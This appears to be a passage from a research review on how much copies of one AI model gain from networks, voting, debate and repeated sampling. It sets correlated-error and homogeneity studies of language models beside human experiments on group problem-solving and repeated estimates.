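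$$\Delta(D) = Q_{\text{sparse}}(D) - Q_{\text{dense}}(D)$$

at whatever value of *D* a group of students or data scientists happens to have. For copies of one model, the value that matters is the one at *D* = 0. To learn how the effect depends on *D*, researchers would have to put groups of similar people and groups of dissimilar people into both kinds of network.

Brackbill and Centola controlled situational differences most tightly. Each person in the efficient network had a counterpart in the ring who began with the same randomly chosen model. The researchers therefore supplied the initial variety, and they could have supplied it to identical searchers too. Their explanation, that early copying makes everyone converge on one solution, does not require the members to differ in any lasting way.

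Even so, some participants had far more training than others. They had taken three advanced statistics courses on average, with a standard deviation of 3.6. The variables also had their real names, so participants could act on hunches about what drives sales. Two people with the same starting model might well try different variables, whereas two copies of a language model might have the same hunch.

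Shore and colleagues could estimate how consistently some participants did better than others, because everyone first solved a smaller problem alone as an aptitude test and many then took part in more than one run. After the researchers adjusted for the test and the circumstances of each run, the remaining differences between people had a standard deviation of about 2.7 cents a minute. By comparison, a member of a caveman group earned roughly 25 cents a minute in a first run on the first problem set. The participants, who came from one university's subject pool and had high average test scores, thus performed fairly similarly.

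They may have differed more in how they searched. Each person chose which keywords to type, and two people who earn the same amount can look for different things. The aptitude test does not measure this difference, which would matter a great deal for copies. If sixteen instances received the same two clues and typed the same keyword, they would all find the same facts.

In at least one experiment, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues varied who was in each group (*The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance*, 2023). The groups differed in average skill, spread of skill, social perceptiveness and diversity of thinking styles. Average skill mattered more than the other three combined. This suggests that a group of equally capable members need not be at a great disadvantage, at least on similar tasks. The experiment did not compare communication networks, so it does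 not show whether diverse groups need different networks from uniform ones.

### Conditional effects

The human experiments show effects that each hold under certain conditions, rather than a general law that efficient networks help or harm. These effects could carry over to copies of one model. Most of the conditions concern how members copy one another and when they communicate, and a designer can control both.

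Sparse links help on a rugged problem if members start from different solutions, copy whole solutions and keep only improvements. Software can pass a solution between instances without error. If the instances then adopt whatever scores best, they will copy more accurately than people do, and dense links could harm them more than the human results suggest. If they instead try something near the solution they receive, as the oil drillers did, dense links could help.

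Breaks in contact help only if group members try different solutions while apart. The people solving the travelling salesperson problem did this without being told to. Copies of one model may not, since the sixteen instances on the grid made similar choices before they had seen one another's.

Clustering helps groups gather facts mainly because members know what others have already found. Copies can have that information as easily as people can, and a parent that divides up the search in advance can avoid duplication without any links between its children.

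## Experiments on one person asked repeatedly, and on assigned dissent

Every group in the experiments above contained people who differed from one another. Psychologists have come closest to studying a group of copies by asking one person the same question several times. That person's answers all draw on the same knowledge and habits, much as the answers from copies of a model all draw on the same weights. Psychologists have also told people to assume they were wrong or to argue against their own group, which resembles a designer's attempt to vary copies through instructions.

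### Repeated estimates

Edward Vul and Harold Pashler introduced the best-known version of the test in *Measuring the crowd within* (2008). Participants answered eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then had to give a second, different answer to each without warning, some immediately and others three weeks later. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) gives figures showing that averaging a person's two answers reduced the squared error of the first answer by about 8 per cent when the second came immediately, and by about 18 per cent when it came three weeks later. The second answers were less accurate than the first, so participants had not looked up the facts in between.

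One can express such a gain as the number of different people, each asked once, whose average would be equally accurate. *The wisdom of crowds in one mind* (Rauhut and Lorenz, 2011) reports that, on this measure, two answers from one person were equivalent to 1.11 people without a delay and 1.32 people with a delay.

The benefit of averaging a person's two answers has replicated better than the added benefit of waiting between them. Steegen and colleagues repeated the experiment under a preregistered plan, with 471 students who answered again immediately and 140 who waited three weeks. Averaging lowered the squared error relative to the first answer in both groups, by 48 points without the delay and 50 with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The delay increased the gain only relative to the second answers, which were less accurate than the first by a larger margin after three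 weeks.

The benefit of asking one person twice is a poor guide to the benefit of asking many times. Rauhut and Lorenz asked 144 participants in Zurich for five answers in a row to questions such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each extra answer from the same person was worth 0.10 of an answer from someone else with two answers, but only 0.05 with five. Rauhut and Lorenz estimated that even unlimited answers from one person would be worth only 1.28 people's answers. Vul and Pashler had treated the fraction as fixed, which would mean that one person could match a crowd of any size by answering often enough.

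On one of their six questions, the average got worse as people added more answers, which would not happen with independent draws from a fixed distribution. Rauhut and Lorenz suggest that some people convinced themselves that their first guess was right and that others guessed more and more wildly.

### A million guesses at a casino

*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) reports the largest test. At the end of 2013, 2014 and 2015, a Dutch casino chain held a competition to guess how many small objects were in a large transparent container. The closest guess won or shared €100,000, and many visitors guessed more than once. The three competitions produced about 1.2 million guesses.

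Van Dolder and van den Assem divide the error of person *i*'s guess number *j*, measured on a logarithmic scale, into three parts:

$$x_{ij} = \mu + u_i + v_{ij}$$

Here μ is the bias that everyone shares, *u* is the person's own lasting bias, and *v* is noise that changes from guess to guess. Write τ² for the variance of the personal biases and σ² for the variance of the noise. If the noise is independent, the average of *t* guesses from one person has an expected squared error of μ² + τ² + σ²/*t*. The average of one guess each from *T* people has an expected squared error of μ² + (τ² + σ²)/*T*. Repetition therefore removes only the noise, while adding people removes the personal biases as well. Setting the two errors equal as *t* grows without limit gives the number of people that unlimited repetition is worth:

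$$T^*_\infty = 1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

In the casino data, τ² was about twice σ², so averaging unlimited guesses from one person would be about as accurate as averaging single guesses from one and a half people. The estimate was somewhat higher when it included people's improvement over successive guesses, or when van Dolder and van den Assem projected it to very long gaps between guesses.

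| Study | Answers from one person | Worth in people |
|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | Two, one straight after the other | 1.11 |
| Vul and Pashler | Two, three weeks apart | 1.32 |
| Rauhut and Lorenz | Unlimited, in one session | 1.28 |
| van Dolder and van den Assem | Unlimited, including improvement with practice | 1.59–2.06 |
| van Dolder and van den Assem | Unlimited, without improvement | 1.46–1.57 |
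| van Dolder and van den Assem | Unlimited, with very long gaps | 1.75–1.99 |

All the players saw the same container, so little besides eyesight, geometry and their understanding of the task could make their estimates differ. Van Dolder and van den Assem expect people to differ more on most real questions, which would make asking one person repeatedly even less useful compared with asking different people.

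Asking more people does not remove the shared bias either. In 2015 the container held 22,186 casino chips, and the geometric mean of more than 400,000 guesses was 41,278, or 86 per cent too high. Copies of one model all have the same *u*, so averaging their answers removes neither μ nor *u*. Averaging answers from different models can cancel some of the biases peculiar to each model, but not any that all the models share.

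### Memory and fresh starts

The parallel between one person asked repeatedly and copies of one model is weakest where memory is involved. A person who guesses again usually remembers the first guess and stays near it. In the casino data, the correlation between a player's first two guesses was above 0.8 when the player entered them together and about 0.5 when the guesses were several weeks apart. Players chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed in other ways from those who did not.

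A designer can run a model instance afresh, without the earlier answer in its context, so that answer cannot influence the new one. A fresh run is therefore more like a player who has completely forgotten the earlier guess, and the last row of the table is the closest human comparison. Even without the effect of memory, one person's repeated guesses were worth no more than guesses from about two people, because forgetting a guess does not change the habits that produced it.

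The figure of two depends on how noisy people's guesses are, so it does not apply directly to models, whose answers may vary much less. For the instances that nearly all chose the centre of the grid, σ² was close to zero, so further runs would have added almost nothing.

Many questions for models require a choice between answers, which can't be averaged like numbers. The nearest human evidence is Carragher and Hancock (2026), *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, in which 113 people judged whether the two photographs in each of 80 pairs showed the same person. They rated every pair three times in one session, on a scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same". Their first judgements were right 81.8 per cent of the time. Combining a person's three ratings raised this to 84.0 per cent, and combining ratings from three different people raised it to 88.5 per cent.

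People changed their verdict at least once on about a fifth of the matching pairs and a third of the non-matching pairs. Averaging a person's three verdicts can correct mistakes only on those pairs, because a mistake made all three times remains in the average. In a second experiment, 83 people did the three rounds a week apart. The main measure of performance showed no added benefit from the delay.

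### Telling people to answer differently

Instructions might produce variety that repeating a question does not. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students to date 40 historical events twice. About half simply made a second estimate. The others had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and estimate again. Herzog and Hertwig call this method *dialectical bootstrapping*.

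Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy by 0.3 percentage points without the instruction and by 4.1 points with it. Averaging the first estimate with another student's improved accuracy by 7.1 points. Herzog and Hertwig concluded that a person's own dissenting opinion was worth about half of somebody else's.

The advantage of the instruction depends on how one measures accuracy. Herzog and Hertwig used each student's median improvement across the 40 questions. Students without the instruction gave the same answer twice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for those with it. A repeated answer counts as zero improvement, and the median was exactly zero for 29 of the 51 students without the instruction. White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, instead compared each student's median error before and after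 averaging. That error fell by 5.1 years in both groups.

Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, accepted that the result depends on the measure. They argued that people are reluctant to change their answers, and that a measure should count overcoming this reluctance as a benefit of the instruction. Even if they are right, the benefit may not carry over to copies that start afresh, because such copies have no earlier answer to change.

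A more recent instruction is closer to the roles that designers assign to models. In *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* (2025), Van de Calseyde and Efendić told people to imagine a friend whose views were very different from their own and to give their second answer as that friend. They ran two experiments with about 1,200 participants each, drawing on a pool of 120 questions. The correlation between first and second answers was 0.33 when people answered as the friend and about 0.75 when they just guessed again. Answering as the friend also put the two answers on opposite sides of the truth about twice as often.

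This variety clearly improved overall accuracy in only one of the two experiments. Imagining the friend helped on hard questions, where first answers tended to be far off, but hurt on easy ones.

Arithmetic explains the pattern. Suppose the truth is 100 and the first answer is 110. Averaging in a second answer reduces the error if the second answer lies between 70 and 110. If the first answer is 102, the second must lie between 94 and 102. A very different second answer will often fall inside the wider range but outside the narrower one. Likewise, assigning contrary roles to copies of a model may help where the model is badly wrong but worsen answers that were nearly right.

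### Assigned and sincere dissent

Groups sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the prevailing view regardless of their own beliefs. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments attributed to three other people but written by the researchers. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some conditions, the third argued for a high award, either out of apparent conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, so only the participant's belief about the dissenter could make a difference.

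Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. Their own experiment compared sincere dissenters with three kinds of devil's advocate: those known to believe what they argued, those known not to, and those whose opinion was unknown. Judged by the number and quality of solutions people produced, sincere dissenters did better than all three.

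In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview with Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth says that someone who truly believes something different stimulates your thinking, but that you can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. Copies of a model need not have this problem, because a designer can pass on an objection without mentioning that another instance was instructed to produce it. Experiments on people can't show whether a model would discount an objection labelled as role-play.

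Real disagreement can also change which evidence a group looks for. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members had preferred the same option beforehand, and in others one member had preferred a different option. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour, and real differences in preference reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

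Assigned dissent can still be useful, and its form can matter. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups using a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer than those using dialectical inquiry, which sets a plan against a counter-plan built on opposite assumptions.

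People can sincerely disagree without having lasting differences. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. They divided the information so that no member could identify the best candidate alone. Groups whose members began with different preferences made better decisions, even when nobody had initially preferred the best candidate.

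Copies of one model can disagree in this way too if their parent gives them different evidence, but a copy that is only told to object has no information the others lack.

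## How much a further identical instance adds: theory and measurement

Two copies of a model that receive the same input can differ only by chance. Computer scientists have studied the case without chance in a problem called leader election, where the processors in a network must choose one of themselves as leader. Aspnes, in *Leader election*, credits Dana Angluin (1980) with the classic result that processors in a ring can't do this if they start without distinct identities. The result holds for deterministic processors, which always do the same thing in the same situation.

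The lecture notes *Leader Election* give the proof round by round. All the processors start in the same state. In each round they send and receive the same messages and do the same computation, so they finish the round in the same state. If one processor declares itself leader, all the others do so at the same time. The argument also rules out dividing a task, because all the processors would pick the same part.

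Distinct labels break the tie, since the processor with the largest label can lead. Different inputs, random choices, or an asymmetric network can also break it. In a star, for example, the central processor has more links than the others. A decomposition tree is asymmetric in this way, so a parent can give each child a different part of the task.

Labels and randomness help only if they change what the instances do. In the grid experiment by He and colleagues, every prompt contained the instance's own number, yet nearly all the instances chose the same cell first. If their choices were independent draws from one distribution, two instances would choose different cells only about once in 1,300 tries. Even uniform random choice divides work poorly. If sixteen instances each pick one of sixteen parts at random, they cover 16 × (1 − (15/16)^16), or about 10.3 parts on average, whereas a parent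 that assigns each instance a different part covers all sixteen.

### Averaging correlated answers

Suppose *n* answerers estimate the same quantity. Each has an error with variance *v*, and any two errors have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[nv + n(n-1)rv\right] = \frac{v}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)r\right]$$

The average of *m* independent answerers would have variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent answerers that the group is worth:

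$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Sixteen answerers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 16/8.5, or about 1.9, independent ones. As the number of answerers *n* grows, this value approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation, so at 0.5 no number of answerers is worth more than two independent ones. Survey statisticians use the formula when they interview several people from one household. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, derive it for repeated attempts by one model. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a report on a mathematics competition for AI systems, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth 2.6 independent attempts.

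The same formula gives the limit of one and a half people for repeated guesses at the Dutch casino. The correlation *r* between two guesses by one person is the share of the variance that comes from lasting personal biases. That share was about two thirds, so 1/*r* is about one and a half.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how strongly errors correlate between copies of the same model. They collected 2.51 million answers from fifteen open-weight models (3 to 72 billion parameters) to 529 questions about quantities that can only be estimated. They measured each error in powers of ten and, much as in the casino study, separated the part shared by all of a model's answers to a question from the noise in a single answer. Across the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of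 0.906, so by the formula thirty copies were worth about 1.1 independent answerers. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7 per cent compared with a single answer. The reduction would have been between 74 and 79 per cent if the model had been unbiased on each question.

The copies did not influence one another. Once Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the error that a model's answers shared on a question, the remaining errors had almost no correlation, so the copies were as independent as random draws can be. Averaging independent answers cancels only the random error, and little of the error was random. Most of the models were small, and larger ones may make smaller errors, but averaging their answers will still help little if most of the error recurs every time.

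The value of *r* also depends on the set of questions. For two Llama 3 models on two mathematics benchmarks, Bay and Yearick found that the correctness of repeated attempts had a correlation of between 0.41 and 0.61. Nearly all of this correlation came from differences in difficulty between problems, because repeated attempts tend to succeed on easy problems and fail on hard ones. In a separate set of attempts by a smaller model, the remaining dependence between attempts at any given problem was below 0.001.

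The leaves of a decomposition tree usually face different questions, so it matters whether a mistake on one question makes a mistake on another more likely. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable link when one model answered the questions independently. Links appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. A parent that puts the same preamble before every sub-question may therefore link their errors in a way that separate prompts would not.

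Correlated errors can sometimes help. Suppose a tree has 81 leaves, each is right 99 per cent of the time, and the parent needs all 81 answers to be right. If the errors are independent, all the answers are right only 44 per cent of the time. If the leaves always fail together, all are right 99 per cent of the time. Correlation does much more harm when copies are supposed to correct or outvote one another than when each does a separate part of the work.

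### Voting and checking

Many questions have answers that can't be averaged, so designers have the copies vote instead. As the number of copies grows, the vote becomes increasingly likely to pick the answer the model is most likely to give to that question, whether or not that answer is right.

Suppose a model answers two-option questions and is right 90 per cent of the time on half of them and 30 per cent of the time on the rest. A single answer is right 60 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote over many answers is right on the first half and wrong on the second, so it scores only 50 per cent. If the two rates were 95 and 55 per cent, a large vote would be right on every question, even though the answers would still be correlated across the set. *Odds Law* (2026) states that, in general, the error rate of a large majority vote approaches the probability that factors shared by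 the voters push their individual accuracy below one half. Positive correlation means that more votes are needed to reach the final accuracy, but it limits that accuracy only if shared errors sometimes push individual accuracy below one half.

Copies can also check each other's work. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If each accepts false claims at rate *p* and their errors have correlation *r*, the rate at which both do so is

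$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

If two checkers each accept 20 per cent of false claims (*p* = 0.2), both accept 4 per cent when their errors are independent and 9.8 per cent when their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the 9.8 per cent only to 8.2 per cent, whereas halving *p* with the correlation still at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2 per cent. A more accurate copy can therefore be a better checker than a somewhat less similar model.

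Gorbett and colleagues mainly tested probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families (8.9 per cent) than for the same family (9.8 per cent), and with another kind of probe it was no lower.

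### Searching for one success

Search differs from averaging and voting because one success is enough, as long as something can recognise it. The organizer in the AsyncThink example could recognise a success by checking the worker's two points against every edge.

Suppose a model can solve half of a set of problems, with a chance of 0.3 on each try, and can never solve the rest. One try solves 15 per cent of the set. The share that eight tries solve is

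$$0.5 \times \left(1 - 0.7^8\right) \approx 0.47$$

or 47 per cent, and no number of tries solves more than 50 per cent. Eight copies therefore triple the number of solved problems, though their average or vote might be little better than a single answer. Someone who saw only the 15 per cent success rate and assumed that every try was independent across the set would expect 1 − 0.85^8, or 73 per cent. The expectation is too high because it spreads the chance of success evenly over all the problems.

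*Coverage* is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. Bay and Yearick used existing records of repeated attempts to compare it with voting, which selects the most common answer. One small Llama model made 256 attempts at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27 per cent of the time, voting was right on 45 per cent of the problems, and coverage was 88 per cent. Voting stopped improving by about 64 attempts, but coverage continued to rise. On 43 per cent of the problems, therefore, the model produced a right answer that voting would discard.

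Coverage can rise very slowly when a benchmark contains many problems that the model rarely solves. In Bay and Yearick's mathematical model of this, the share of unsolved problems eventually falls in proportion to *n*^(−α), where *n* is the number of attempts and a smaller α means more such problems. If α is 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts.

The ceiling on coverage depends on the prompt as well as the weights. A copy may have no chance of answering a question without a crucial document, but may succeed on the first try with it. A parent can raise the ceiling by giving its children different evidence or starting points, while more tries from the same prompt would not raise it.

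### Talk between like agents

Copies can also exchange answers. In *multi-agent debate*, several instances answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, modelled this mathematically. Each agent holds a positive number α for every possible answer, and its chance of giving answer *k* is

$$P(y = k) = \frac{\alpha^{(k)}}{\sum_j \alpha^{(j)}}$$

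After each round, the agent counts how many of the agents it can see, itself included, gave answer *k*, and adds that number to α^(*k*). An answer therefore becomes more likely each time an agent gives it.

Take three agents that all see one another and choose between two answers. Each starts with 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, and so has a 60 per cent chance of being right. After one round, there are four possibilities:

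| Right answers among the three | Probability | Each agent's chance of being right next time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |

The probability-weighted average of the last column is exactly 60 per cent. Talk moves some groups towards the truth and others away from it, and the two effects cancel. Mathematicians call a process a *martingale* if its expected next value always equals its present value.

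A majority vote among the three agents is more accurate than a single agent. The majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time if they vote before they talk, but 64.2 per cent if they vote after one round of talk, because agents that have read the same answers tend to be wrong on the same questions.

The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it sees. Copies that all see one another always meet this condition. In a sparse network, copies see different answers and their beliefs diverge, so the condition can fail for a particular agent in a particular round. But if all the agents start with the same belief, their expected accuracy still does not change, because each new belief is a fixed-weight average of earlier beliefs with the same expected value. So in this model, no communication network can raise the expected accuracy of an individual copy.

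The result depends on agents counting answers without weighing the reasons for them. The agents in Lazer and Friedman's simulation could see how well each solution scored, so copying raised their average quickly. Something similar could happen in debate if instances recognise correct arguments. Choi and colleagues tested an extreme version in which an instance that had given the right answer kept it from then on. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic questions was 68 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in ordinary debate. The method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the right answer, but it shows how much debate could gain if instances held on to correct answers.

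In their main experiments, groups of five copies answered questions from seven benchmarks. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without talk | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds, all see all | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after two rounds, sparse links | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Vote after five rounds, all see all | 70.5% | 67.6% |
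| Vote after five rounds, sparse links | 71.6% | 67.5% |

Voting accounts for most of the gain over one instance, and the choice of network makes little difference. The theory fits less well on some individual tasks. On arithmetic questions, a vote among five copies of the Qwen model was correct 99 per cent of the time before discussion, but only 67 per cent after five rounds in which every copy saw all the others' responses. A single instance was correct 81 per cent of the time. If discussion left each copy's accuracy unchanged, even a group in complete agreement should be correct about as often as one instance, so discussion seems to have reduced accuracy here. Both models are small by current standards, and a stronger model may judge arguments better.

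### How alike the outputs are

The best-known evidence on open-ended requests comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 requests with many good answers, such as writing a motto for a social media page. They represented each response's meaning as a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Responses from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

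Responses to unrelated requests are a poor baseline, because any two relevant answers to the same request will share a topic and vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas. These had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still real repetition, but less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

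Schaeffer and colleagues also tested fifteen newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and found an average similarity of 0.805 between responses from the same model. When they asked for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the 750 responses compared time to a river. Others compared it to glaciers, pickpockets and calligraphers. Copies of these models can produce unusual ideas, but a designer who draws only a few samples may not see any.

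People also compare time to a river, and neither study measured how varied human responses would be. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared the variety of responses from 102 people and 22 models on three creativity tests, in which participants thought of uses for everyday objects, wrote chains of associated words and listed ten unrelated words. The models did as well as people or better on individual originality, but their answers were much more alike than people's. This remained true when Wenger and Kenett kept only one model from each of seven developers. Copies of one model have even more in common than models from different developers do.

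### Shared errors

Shared mistakes matter more than similar wording when a group votes or checks its own work. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. This agreement was more common between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. As models become more accurate, their remaining errors may therefore be harder to correct by voting.

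A later benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, although 98.4 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

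Part of this agreement comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong option attracts people as well. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compares models with people. Nine models from seven families did tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39 on the main dataset, which made the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. Across three datasets, the equivalent number of independent votes was between 2.2 and 2.5 for models and between 4.0 and 5.8 for people. But Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so mistakes that most people share didn't count as errors, which makes people look more independent than they are.

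Forecasting avoids that problem because forecasts can be checked against what happened. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, though on different questions.

All these comparisons are between different models. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested both different models and repeated answers from one model on the same questions. Errors had a correlation of 0.591 when the two answers came from different models and 0.906 when they came from the same one. By the formula, thirty answers from different models are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and thirty from the same model are worth about 1.1.

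### Whether post-training narrows output

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then *post-train* it to give useful answers, using example responses, comparisons between responses, and rewards. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied this process in Olmo 3, a model family whose developers released a version from each stage. They drew sixteen answers to each prompt across fifteen tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The final version that reasons before answering kept 38 per cent of the base model's diversity, and the final version that answers directly kept 34 per cent.

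The amount of diversity lost depended on the training data and method. The reasoning version lost most of its diversity when it was trained on examples written by only two other models. Versions trained only with rewards, without the examples and comparisons, kept 93 per cent of their diversity on average.

Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers, which are no loss, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers alone. On one test of following instructions, about 83 per cent of the decline remained, so most of it was a real loss of variety. On a programming test, only 38 per cent remained. In creative writing, stories from the two final versions beat the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time, even though they were more alike.

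Turning off written reasoning in the reasoning version did not restore the diversity and made the answers less accurate. But Karouzos and colleagues measured only the final answers, and copies that agree on an answer may have reached it by different methods. A parent that reads its children's working could use these differences, which a vote discards.

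## Experiments on networks of identical model instances

The closest test of whether copies of one model reproduce a human network effect is a rerun of Wildcat Wells, the oil-drilling game in which people did better in networks with short paths. He et al. kept the eight networks of sixteen players and the fifteen rounds, but put an instance of gpt-oss-120b in every position. Nearly all of these instances started at the exact centre of the map. A variant of the experiment used a single sentence to remove this common start.

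### Sixteen instances in the oil-drilling game

Each instance had to maximise its own total payoff. Before every choice, it received a list of the cells that it and its three neighbours had tried and their payoffs. The original maps are not public, so He and colleagues made 60 new ones, each with a single highest point worth 100. The easy maps had no other planted peaks, the moderate ones had three and the hard ones had eight, worth between 70 and 85. Cells worth at least 80 covered about 20 per cent of an easy map and 5 per cent of a hard one. Every network played every map once, for a total of 480 games.

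The variant added an instruction to the first-round prompt for each instance to choose its first cell uniformly at random. Later prompts were unchanged. The added instruction raised the average payoff per choice by 9.44 points on the 100-point scale.

The starting positions matter so much because they affect whether the instances have anything to tell each other. If all sixteen start on the centre cell, they learn the same payoff and at first have nothing to pass on. On a hard map, a single cell has roughly a 5 per cent chance of being worth 80 or more, so sixteen randomly chosen cells include at least one that good with probability 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56 per cent. Each instance sees only four of the sixteen, its own and its neighbours', and the chance that those four include a good cell is about 19 per cent. Information about a good cell therefore often has to pass along the network, and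 the length of the paths can matter.

To measure the effect of the network, He and colleagues fitted the equation

$$\bar{f} = a + \beta\,\ell(G) + \varepsilon$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the mean payoff per choice in a game, ℓ(*G*) is the network's average path length, and *a* varies with the difficulty of the map. A negative slope β means that groups with shorter paths earned more. The ranges in the table run from hard maps to easy ones.

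| Players | Slope β | *p*-value | Mean payoff in last round | Games in which someone found 99 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instances, default prompt | −0.41 | 0.62 | 84–91 | 25–54% |
| Instances, random first choice | −1.37 | 0.003 | 93–97 | 62–76% |
| Bayesian agents, first rule | −0.99 | 0.026 | 97–100 | 91–99% |
| Bayesian agents, second rule | −1.26 | 0.005 | 97–100 | 91–99% |
| People, original experiment | −4.65 | 0.010 | different maps | different maps |

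With random first choices, the instances showed the human pattern, but the effect was small. The longest and shortest average paths differ by 1.67 links, so a slope of −1.37 points per link amounts to about 2.3 points, a quarter of the gain from the random start. The human slope is steeper, but people played on different maps, so the sizes are not comparable. The human result is also less certain than it appears, because its *p*-value rises to 0.08 when the analysis uses one average for each of the eight networks.

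The network may still have affected instances that started at the centre, despite the *p*-value of 0.62. In an analysis that first averaged the games for each network at each difficulty, the slope for these instances had a standard error of 0.35, so it could plausibly be anywhere from about −1.1 to +0.3. The instances' slopes for central and random starts differ by 0.96, with a standard error of roughly 0.5 if the estimates are independent. The experiment is therefore very strong evidence that a random start raised payoffs, but only suggestive evidence that it changed the effect of the network.

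The Bayesian agents are simple programs that He and colleagues built for comparison. Each one fits a smooth surface to all the payoffs that it and its neighbours have seen, and so gets a predicted payoff μ(*x*) and an uncertainty σ(*x*) for every cell *x*. Under the first rule, the agent drills where

$$\mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

is highest, with κ setting how much it values uncertain cells. Under the second rule, it drills where it expects the largest improvement on the best payoff so far. All sixteen agents in a game follow the same rule, and they differ only in their random starting cells and in what they have seen. They still earned more in networks with shorter paths. In this game, then, efficient networks can help a group that has no lasting differences at all. The Bayesian agents also beat the model instances while working from the same kind of record, so the instances must have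 made poorer use of what they saw.

The results did not support Lazer and Friedman's prediction that inefficient networks do better on rugged problems. The slope did not change detectably with the difficulty of the map for any of the four kinds of artificial player. Because total payoff penalises slow search and the prediction concerns the final solution, the last round matters too. In that round, every slope lay between −0.3 and +0.3 and none was distinguishable from zero, so long paths did not lead to better final positions either. The game may make it too easy to avoid settling on a lower peak for the predicted effect to appear, because the prompt mentioned that the best cell pays exactly 100, which gave an instance on a peak worth 80 a reason to keep looking.

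### Copying and the loss of variety

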